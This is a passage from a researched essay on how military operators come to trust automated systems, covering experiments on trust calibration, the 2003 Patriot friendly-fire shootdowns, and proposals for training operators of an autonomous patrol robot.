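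Most of the pilots then talked to an expert on the collision system. When he showed them a video of a successful test at high speed and close range, it affected their trust almost immediately, according to the researchers, who did not measure the effect. One success is very weak evidence of how often a system fails. The researchers warned that such videos could make people trust a system too much, and recommended showing failures as well.

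Experience can also leave trust unchanged when it ought to change. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) had 22 Army drone operators fly an hour-long simulated mission. An automated aid alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles, and they checked each alert themselves. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the other half. The groups' scores hardly differed on two standard trust questionnaires.

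The operators may still have noticed a difference between the aids. Those with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. Trust also differed between the groups once the researchers accounted for tiredness, most of all among the most tired operators. But these were a few comparisons among many, and dividing 22 people by accuracy and three levels of tiredness leaves fewer than four per group on average. The researchers had planned for 34 participants before the pandemic interrupted recruitment.

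An hour may be too short to tell the two aids apart. If an operator sees ten alerts in a session, an aid that is right 70% of the time will get at least nine right in about 15% of sessions, and one that is right 90% of the time will get eight or fewer right in about 26%. Many operators would therefore form the wrong impression by chance. Wood's handlers would have months, but even they would see rare failures too seldom to estimate how common they are. Testers who run thousands of trials can estimate this much more accurately.

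Experience may be better at showing people which machine to distrust. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which pilots dealt with several drones, one of them unreliable. That drone's failures did not noticeably lower their trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that this single study needed repeating.

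### Trust borrowed from other people

Most operators will use a machine because testers passed it, an authority approved it and a commander issued it, without having trained alongside it for months or run thousands of trials. Simmel noticed that institutions let strangers do business while knowing very little about each other, and armed forces work in much the same way. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), which surveyed American service members, found that their trust in AI systems depended partly on regulatory oversight, as well as on the machines' technical specifications and perceived effectiveness. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise argues that making AI interpretable cannot secure trust unless military organisation, culture and leadership also change.

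Trusting a machine on other people's word is justified when those people have good evidence for what they say and the operator has good reason to believe they do. The British interviewee who trusted systems because he was told to may or may not meet this standard, depending on who told him and what they knew.

Trust based on certification can also be circular. Lyons and colleagues explain that an authority certifying a system implicitly argues that it is safe enough in a particular context, and that aviation authorities rely heavily on the human pilot to handle whatever the tests didn't cover. If the operator relies on the machine because the authority approved it, and the authority approved it because the operator would catch its mistakes, nobody has dealt with the untested conditions.

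Warnings can also get lost. Suppose a tester finds that the recogniser fails near buildings, and her warning must pass through the certifier, the commander and the instructor to reach the operator. If each of the four handovers preserves it nine times in ten, it reaches the operator only about 66% of the time. An approval is simpler to pass on than the conditions attached to it, so operators may have more confidence in the system than the testers had. Later changes to the software make the problem worse. According to *Principles into Practice*, the British directive JSP 936 requires assessment throughout a system's life. This helps an operator only if she hears the results.

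Commanders already delegate without knowing how subordinates will do a job. Under mission command, which many Western armed forces follow, a commander states the purpose and the limits and lets subordinates choose the method. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think this is a better model for highly autonomous machines than constant control, though they find that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. In the Australian doctrine they cite, a commander's trust depends on a subordinate's competence at the task, and the commander keeps responsibility and accountability. International talks on autonomous weapons have given such ideas little attention. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland observes that regulators discuss human control at length but hardly mention trust in the system.

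Different people in this chain need to understand different things. The designers and testers need the most mechanical understanding, because they must work out which untested conditions could matter and where an enemy might look for a weakness. The certifier needs to know enough to challenge their tests. The commander needs to know the limits those tests establish and be willing to cancel a mission that falls outside them. The operator must be able to recognise those limits in the field and have the authority to stop. She can take the reasons for them on trust as long as she can reach someone who knows them, but if she is out of contact when an untested condition arises, she has only her own knowledge to rely on.

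## What do the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about understanding and trust?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado were poorly connected to the rest of the air defence network, so they had to judge the system's output largely on their own. Several inquiries found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system. It is harder to tell whether crews who understood it better would have trusted it less or made better decisions.

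### What Patriot did by itself

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. In 2003, the control station was a van in which two people conducted the engagement. The computer tracks objects on the radar and classifies them, for example as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, but otherwise has few chances to influence an engagement in automatic mode.

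Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step.

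### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain). According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery used an electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF) to challenge the object and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

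Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

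The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted challenge but lacked the codes for an unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the battery's crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have helped them recognise the Tornado.

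According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have watched the track for a while if they had a minute, but they had almost no chance to do so in less than ten seconds.

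The US military's own investigation found no negligence. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, some commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. They kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This precaution contributed to the second shootdown on 2 April, eleven days after the first.

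Two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary of what followed. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the command centre. Seconds later, a second battery detected what it took to be a missile and decided that it was the target. The matching reports made the operators at both batteries and the command centre increasingly confident.

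In Hawley's account, the missile track was a false one caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who was in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, making a launcher ready caused it to fire. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a target and found one of the F/A-18s, and the aircraft's pilot was killed.

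The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, which states that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that the process violated proper procedures. This wording fits Hawley's account better than the Post's does. The summary still differs from his account on one point, because it describes operators mistaking the jet for a missile and does not mention interference.

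An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. US Central Command announced that nobody would face disciplinary action.

### What the crews did not know

The clearest gap was in behavioural understanding. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the test results never reached operator training, tactics or standing procedures, so crews could go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The British board likewise found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

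Crews also needed to consider how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose Patriot mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would identify 99.99% of friendly flights correctly, but it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong.

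The accuracy of the warnings varied by type. By Hawley's count, US batteries carried out 11 engagements. Ten were against supposed ballistic missiles, nine of which were real. The eleventh was against the Tornado, which was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. The crew that shot it down could not have known these totals in advance, but instructors could have told them that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber missiles.

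Mechanical understanding might have helped the crew interpret the missing IFF reply. The computer uses the lack of a reply to identify a missile, so the silence was not separate evidence that the computer was right. If the crew treated it as confirmation, they counted the same clue twice. Understanding the classification criteria might also have helped them realize that a descending aircraft with broken IFF could produce the symbol on their screen. The board's summary doesn't specify whether they knew the criteria, so it leaves unclear whether they lacked this knowledge or failed to use it.

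The matching reports before the second shootdown were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because two batteries of the same design can make the same mistake.

The tactical director's error is harder to classify. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would happen when the launchers became ready. If he did not know, he lacked information about the system's current state, which classroom teaching could not have supplied. If he forgot, the problem was recalling what he had learned while under pressure.

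Other causes had nothing to do with what the crews knew. The table lists the main ones the British inquiry found, with changes that would have addressed them.

| Cause of the Tornado shootdown | What might have removed it |
|---|---|
| Criteria too broad for the threat from Iraq | Narrower settings in the software |
| An IFF fault that the aircrew could not see | A cockpit warning and an IFF check after take-off |
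| Missing codes and communications equipment | Delivery of both before the battery began operating |
| A return route that took no account of Patriot positions | Joint planning by air and ground forces |
| Weak safeguards in the self-defence rules | Stricter conditions for firing |

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of testing, dated the problems with identifying friends and foes to tests in the early 1990s. Knowing this history could not have repaired the IFF, but it would have given a crew reason to treat a missing reply as weak evidence of an enemy.

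### How the Army taught trust

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, was worried about Patriot crews' lack of vigilance and what he called their "absolute trust in automation". He asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the crews had reached that point. In 2004, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

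Hawley concluded that Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had made the Army overconfident. The Army's culture came to emphasise "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews trained largely on drills they could perform well without learning to question how the system classified a target. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry concluded that such a lethal weapon needed better-trained crews.

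Hawley puts most of the blame on earlier decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders rather than on the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. The designers had automated what they could and left operators to catch the mistakes, without establishing whether people could do that job. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew that accepts every recommendation makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice.

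Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so he had some stake in this diagnosis. But the British board also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the Defense Science Board found that they learned to trust its software. It added that a largely automatic system would be necessary against heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, and the sky was full of coalition aircraft. These conditions called for more human involvement.

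The Patriot crews had learned little about how classification could fail, yet they trusted it a great deal. This counts against an older claim, repeated by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) in *The Human Side of Automation*, that operators will trust a "black box" less than a machine whose logic they understand. The crews' confidence seems to have come from instruction and the system's reputation rather than from understanding.

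### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain approval, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

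The Army later made more lasting changes. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. This control replaced the improvised practice of leaving launchers on standby. The Army also added oversight in the chain of command and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's classifications and show them how. Hawley considers the most important change to be that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong.

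He was less satisfied with how well crews could act on that knowledge. In 2005 and 2006, he watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software. Its crews completed their training without reaching the required performance, and during the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The Pentagon's testing director concluded from a later test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

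Hawley reported that, by 2017, courses were still not substantially longer and soldiers still left their posts before becoming fully proficient. He also reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show whether these mistakes had become less common. It does suggest that telling crews a system is fallible is not enough for them to recognise when it is wrong.

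### Would deeper understanding have helped?

Hawley thinks operators often need to know in depth how a complex system works, including how its algorithms determine its actions, to intervene correctly. The Tornado shootdown is the better example for his view. If the board's estimate of one minute is right, a crew who understood the classification criteria would have had a reason to doubt the symbol and some time to act on it.

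One sentence of behavioural knowledge, "A descending aircraft whose IFF has failed can appear as an anti-radiation missile," might have helped the crew as much as knowing the criteria. But a crew that knew the criteria could also recognise a false alarm that nobody had described to them. Neither kind of knowledge would have made it safe to wait, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar in the meantime.

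The F/A-18 shootdown shows that less trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Commanders who put their launchers on standby were already wary of relying on Patriot. Their precaution failed because it depended on everyone remembering how launcher status and automatic mode worked together, so in this case operators' distrust was safe only if they understood the system.

Two accidents are too few to measure the value of such understanding. Investigators began with the failures and looked for causes, and they had no better-taught crews for comparison. Crews from the same training system also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

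A simulator experiment could supply the missing comparison by teaching some crews how Patriot classifies objects and others only the situations in which it tends to be wrong. The score would have to count missiles stopped as well as friendly aircraft spared, because a crew in 2003 who trusted Patriot so little that they never fired would have spared every friendly aircraft but let every missile through.

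## How should operators be trained?

The US Army once trained Patriot crews to trust their system without question. It later taught them that the system could be wrong, yet crews still made mistakes in tests. Besides telling people how much to trust a machine, instructors can explain how its parts work together, list its limits, let trainees see it fail, drill the whole team, or have soldiers help to build and test it. Researchers have tried several of these methods, mostly on students running simulated equipment. Trust, reliance and performance often changed by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

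### Lessons on how the system works

In the experiment by Hockey and colleagues, teaching people how a simulated cabin air system worked helped them with unfamiliar faults. An earlier experiment on the same simulator was less encouraging. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 people to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system, which controlled oxygen, pressure and temperature automatically until something broke. One group learned how the subsystems affect one another and how to use that knowledge when a fault occurred, while the other learned exact procedures. Everyone took an hour-long test, and 17 returned for a second test eight months later without practising in between.

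The group that studied the system learned more about it, scoring 2.6 out of 6 on knowledge in the first test, compared with 0.7 for the procedure group. But this knowledge barely improved their control of the cabin. Over the two tests, their readings were outside the safe limits 3.7% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the procedure group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who understood the system switched more of it to manual control than they could manage, and sometimes intervened unnecessarily. During the hardest faults, they also missed 31% of the routine tank readings they had to record, while the procedure group missed 9%.

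Sauer and colleagues suspect that learning about the system made people overconfident, though they didn't measure confidence. If so, mechanical understanding can cause underreliance. A soldier who knows how her robot steers might take over whenever it pauses, and stop watching the treeline while she drives.

Knowledge of the system may have lasted well, however. The procedure group took an average of 92 seconds to identify a fault in the first test and 131 seconds eight months later. The group that had studied the system took 109 seconds and then 113. The groups had only ten and seven people, so this is weak evidence at best. Everyone's control of the cabin improved over the eight months, perhaps because the second test repeated the first.

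Hockey and colleagues recommend teaching both procedures and knowledge of the system, which seems sensible because each helped with different tasks. The lessons should probably focus on how the parts connect. In an exploratory study with simulated space-station equipment, people seemed to cope better with new tasks if they had learned the systems as a whole rather than one component at a time. This fits Kieras and Bovair's condition that trainees must be able to work out what to do from what they know.

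### Lessons on limits

Instructors can also tell operators how often the machine is right without explaining how it works. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment, funded by the US Air Force, in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or enemy, and students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, all four drones' labels were always right, while for others, one drone's labels were right only 70% of the time. Some students were told the accuracy figures in advance and received feedback after every answer, while the rest received neither.

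Students without this information trusted all the drones about equally, even when one was unreliable. Those who had it adjusted their trust to each drone's accuracy but identified only slightly more targets correctly, possibly because doubting a label helps only if checking it leads to a better answer, and 2.5 seconds may not have been long enough to do that. The experiment combined the accuracy figures with feedback, so it can't show which of them improved calibration.

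Accuracy figures are close to what some future officers say would persuade them. GovExec's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes a survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, most of whom were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. The respondents found safety, accuracy, reliability and less harm to civilians and friendly forces more persuasive than benefits such as cost savings.

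How a driver understands a system's limits may matter more in an emergency than how much she trusts it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied 26 people using a system that keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. When the system failed, drivers' reactions depended on their mental model of it, but their trust in it had no detectable effect. The experiment was too small to rule one out, but it still gives instructors a reason to correct trainees' mistaken ideas about a machine before addressing their trust in it.

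Official advice has not always treated calibrated trust as the goal. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Defense Science Board recommended in 2012 that training should "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". Anania and colleagues, who study training for the US Navy, list calibrated trust as the attitude crews need, along with knowledge of how a system works internally, skill at finding faults and the ability to recognise unusual signs. A course that aimed only to build trust could succeed without teaching any of the last three.

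### Practice with failures

Experiencing a failure can teach people something that a warning doesn't. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a version of the life-support simulator with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults that occurred during training.

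In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had presumably learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training.

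But practising with missed faults did not prepare students for wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students trained with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses. They then checked its diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. Training for the patrol robot would therefore need to include both vehicles that its recognition aid mislabels and vehicles that it fails to mark.

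*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, found a clearer benefit from experiencing wrong diagnoses. Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half were only warned. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed it, compared with nine of the other 44.

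Among the students who used the aid longest in this experiment, an early failure sharply lowered trust. While the aid was working correctly, their trust remained below that of students who had not seen an early failure. But the students who had seen one checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, without taking noticeably longer.

Of the eleven students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that would have shown the error. Most of the five seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in. Instructors should therefore ask trainees what a reading means, not just whether they looked at it.

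*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, is more pessimistic. It reports that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from giving automated advice too much weight. The experiments with deliberate failures support a milder conclusion, since errors became rarer but did not disappear. In both experiments, the first and last failures came on the same day, so the results don't show whether the benefit would last until a deployment.

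Deliberate failures could also give trainees the wrong idea of how often a machine fails. If a robot's aid misses one vehicle in five during training but only one in 100 in the field, trainees may learn to ignore correct labels. The instructor can reduce this risk by telling trainees the failure rate in the field and including some long patrols on which nothing goes wrong.

### Training the whole team

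*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared a course meant to calibrate trust with one meant to improve teamwork. Thirty teams photographed targets with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In each team, one participant planned the route and another operated the camera. The pilot was a person in another room following a script, though the participants believed it was a computer program.

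Every team had a half-hour slide lesson and a 40-minute practice mission, in one of three versions. Ten teams had ordinary training. Ten had calibration training, in which they were told the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and they would have to be persistent with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher suggested it might be malfunctioning and they should resend the message. The last ten had coordination training, in which the pilot waited only 20 seconds, instead of 60, before sending information or asking for what it needed. The researchers hoped the teams would pick up the habit of sharing information early.

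The teams then flew five missions. In some, the pilot made mistakes, such as misunderstanding messages. In the last mission, simulated hackers took control of the pilot, which flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. The researchers also created equipment failures, such as a blank screen or a broken communication link.

After the missions, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than either of the other groups. Their trust had stayed about the same since the first mission. But they were no better than teams with ordinary training at overcoming the pilot's mistakes or photographing targets efficiently. Teams with coordination training did better at both. None of the courses made a clear difference to how teams handled equipment failures.

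The name "calibration training" may overstate the result, because steady trust can be misplaced, and a longer trust questionnaire found no clear difference between the courses. Participants also couldn't fly the aircraft themselves, as Johnson and colleagues point out. They had to work with the pilot or give up, so there were few decisions that better-placed trust could improve. The patrol robot's operator can reject a label and judge the picture herself, so calibration might help her more.

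Low trust can also accompany poor performance. Using a similar simulated aircraft, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found that low-performing teams trusted the artificial team member less than other teams did. Low trust may have made these teams perform worse, but they may also have lost trust after a series of poor missions.

### Simulators and games

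Simulators let instructors stage failures that would be rare or dangerous in the field. They can also record trust as it changes. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people directed simulated drones to tornado survivors and could update a trust rating at any time. The quality of the software's route suggestions changed every three minutes without warning. Behaviour that indicated high trust was more common when people reported high trust. Previous drone experience made no significant difference to results such as the number of survivors found, but only five participants had been drone pilots or sensor operators.

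In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put the same kind of rating scale on a tablet in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen novices each directed four drone aircraft, and the scale blinked if they had not used it for 45 seconds. Neither experiment tested a training course, but an instructor could use a record of these ratings to see whether a trainee's trust falls when the advice gets worse, whereas a questionnaire at the end would show only one overall impression.

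A simulator can only include the failures its programmers know about. If they don't know that fog affects the robot's laser, trainees will practise in fog with a laser that works perfectly, and may learn to trust it too much.

Games could also let soldiers shape the machine's behaviour. According to GovExec, Yurkovich's robot-training game was part of a plan to give each Marine a removable device containing the robot's software. The Marine would train the software on a game console, then plug the device into a real robot for exercises and operations. If this worked, different Marines' robots could behave differently, and a tester's accuracy figures for one might not apply to another. A Marine might also know his own robot well but have trouble with a borrowed one.

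### Building, repairing and testing

Many Ukrainian drone units run workshops in which soldiers assemble, repair and modify the aircraft they fly. American forces have moved in the same direction. In August 2025, the US Army began a three-week course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, that teaches soldiers to build and repair small drones as well as fly them. The Marine Corps formed an Attack Drone Team in January 2025 to develop and spread skill with small armed drones. In December 2025, the Army announced an officer specialty in AI and machine learning that includes graduate-level study.

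Building a drone teaches a soldier how the battery, motors, radio and camera depend on one another, which helps her trace faults. It teaches her much less about a neural network that recognises targets, because she installs the network as a finished file.

None of the training experiments described above had people build or repair a machine, so they can't show how doing so affects trust. Yurkovich's experiment comes closest, and Marines who believed they had trained their robot did not clearly trust it more. Builders might become more cautious after seeing how easily a connector comes loose, or more attached to something they made. To find out, researchers could randomly assign soldiers to build a drone or spend the same number of hours flying one, then have both groups use the same mix of sound and faulty drones.

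Soldiers can also learn about a machine by helping to test it. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues) describes a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers used crewed vehicles together with armed robotic ones. The soldiers did live gunnery and tactical exercises while researchers measured trust within the crews. Soldiers in such trials can see failures that a later course might mention only briefly. But only a few soldiers can take part, and the developers may change the prototype before the rest of the army receives it.

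Testing can help instructors too. Anania and colleagues, citing the Defense Science Board, note that developers often build unmanned systems before anyone fully understands how the armed forces will use them. The board recommended a shared channel through which operators could report how a system behaved in training and on missions. Instructors could use those reports to simulate new failures for trainees to practise handling.

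### What each person needs to know

Operators, maintainers, commanders and testers make different decisions, so giving them all the same course would waste time. The table applies this to the patrol robot, whose aid compares vehicles with a stored library.

| Role | Mechanical understanding | Behavioural understanding | A question they should be able to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the camera, laser and satellite receiver each feed | Accuracy in tested conditions, and which conditions are untested | The distance reading has vanished. Which labels can I still use? |
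| Maintainer | Every connection, and how to test each part | The symptoms of each fault, and which repairs can affect accuracy | I have changed the lens. What must I check before the robot goes out? |
| Commander | Enough to question the people who know more | Where the robot may go, and how many errors to expect | Half the route is dusty. Is the robot still worth sending? |
| Tester | How the design could produce failures | Error rates, and how many trials support them | What have we not tried, and why might it matter? |

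Repair requires more than knowing which part fits. If a new lens magnifies the picture slightly more than the old one, every vehicle looks wider. The picture still looks perfect, but the aid will overestimate every vehicle's size unless someone adjusts its settings.

The commander can estimate how many vehicles the aid will mislabel. Suppose she expects the patrol to meet 40 vehicles, half of them in dust, and the aid is right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% in dust. She should expect about one wrong label in clear air and eight in dust. She may still send the robot, but she should make sure the operator has time to study the picture when there is dust. She can give that order without knowing how the aid calculates size.

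In a small unit, one soldier may be both operator and maintainer, and would need the knowledge in both rows of the table. The tester's knowledge is the hardest to replace, because everyone else depends on the tester to discover the system's limits.

### A course for one robot

This hypothetical 12-hour course for the patrol robot's operators combines the methods that have some supporting evidence. The hours are estimates that an instructor would have to adjust.

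| Part | Hours | What trainees do |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1.5 | Trace what each sensor feeds, and work out what happens when it fails |
| Limits | 1.5 | Learn the aid's accuracy in clear air and dust, and measure their own without it |
| Drills | 3 | Stop the robot, take over the steering and report faults until the steps are automatic |
| Failures | 4 | Run simulated patrols on which the aid sometimes mislabels vehicles and sometimes misses them |
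| Test | 2 | Predict the robot's behaviour in new situations, then run a timed patrol |

Trainees measure their own accuracy because whether they should accept the aid's labels depends on how well they can identify vehicles themselves. A soldier who correctly identifies only 50% of vehicles in dust should accept the aid's labels in those conditions, but a better spotter should not.

The prediction test uses situations the lessons have not covered. For each one, the trainee reads a statement about what the robot will do and gives the probability that it is true. The instructors then run the robot and record what it does. Here are invented answers from two trainees.

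| New situation | Statement | Trainee A | Trainee B | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tank in thin fog | The aid labels it as something smaller | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| The satellite receiver places the robot 20 metres too far east | The robot passes east of its waypoint | 10% | 60% | No |
| A tank with its lower half behind a wall | The aid labels it correctly | 30% | 20% | No |
| A full-size inflatable tank | The aid labels it as military | 70% | 30% | Yes |
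| A tank in unfamiliar paint, in clear air | The aid labels it correctly | 90% | 40% | Yes |

The instructor can mark the answers with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. For each statement, she subtracts the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") from the trainee's probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Trainee A's squares are 0.04, 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, for a score of 0.048. Trainee B scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time.

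Trainee A seems to have used the fact that the aid relies on outline and size. Trainee B seems to expect trouble whenever something is unusual, so she underestimates the aid when only the paint has changed. She would have done well on a test made up entirely of failures just by being suspicious, so the test also has to include unusual situations that the system handles well.

If instructors run each situation only once, trainees' scores depend too much on luck. If they run the fog test 20 times and the aid labels the tank as something smaller in 16 of them, a trainee's best possible answer is 80%. The instructors can then compare each trainee's probability with that frequency, so nobody loses marks because of one odd run. They also need many more than five situations to tell trainees of similar skill apart.

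Operators can predict a system well and still make bad decisions about it, like the people who understood the life-support system but took over too much of it. On the timed patrol, the trainee has to accept or reject labels while answering the radio. Her score alone is a poor guide, because with 40 vehicles luck could easily move it by five percentage points either way. The instructor can learn more by checking whether she accepts most labels where the aid is better than she is and few where it is worse.

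The same test could show whether the lesson on connections is worth its 90 minutes. Half the class could spend that time on extra simulated patrols instead. If that half predicted the robot's behaviour in new situations as well as the other half did, the instructor could drop the lesson.

### Forgetting, updates, secrecy and cost

People forget warnings that they never have to use. In one driving experiment, 51 people received different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. As they used the system, limitations they had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. A patrol that spends six months in clear air may forget about dust. A short simulated patrol every few months, with a few failures included, would probably remind them better than rereading a manual, though none of the experiments on deliberate failures tested refresher training.

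Software updates are harder to handle because they can make what operators have correctly learned untrue. Suppose the developers adjust the robot's aid so that its accuracy rises from 60% to 90% in dust but falls from 95% to 70% in clear air. With half the vehicles in each condition, its average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 80%, so the developers might briefly announce the update as an improvement. An operator who is right 80% of the time by herself, and hasn't heard the details, will keep accepting labels only in clear air. Her score will fall from 87.5% to 75%, below the 80% she would get by ignoring the aid. If someone tells her to accept labels only in dust, she will get 85% right.

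Some of what operators learn stays true after a software update. The system still has a laser, and its camera still can't see through a wall. But accuracy figures and the way the software uses a sensor's readings may change with every version, so instructors could record which version each lesson describes. Testers could run each new version through the situations in the prediction test before its release, and tell operators which answers had changed.

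Secrecy can keep this information from the people who need it. If a manufacturer refuses to reveal its algorithms, instructors can still run the prediction test, since it depends only on what the robot does. But testers without access to the design or the training data have to guess which new conditions might cause trouble. An army could require that access in the purchase contract.

The list of conditions in which the robot fails is also the information an enemy would most like to capture. If the army classifies it too strictly, operators will go on missions without it. A card with the instruction "In dust, judge for yourself" reveals less than a table of error rates and is enough for the most common decision. Operators can learn the rest in simulated practice, so they don't have to carry it in writing.

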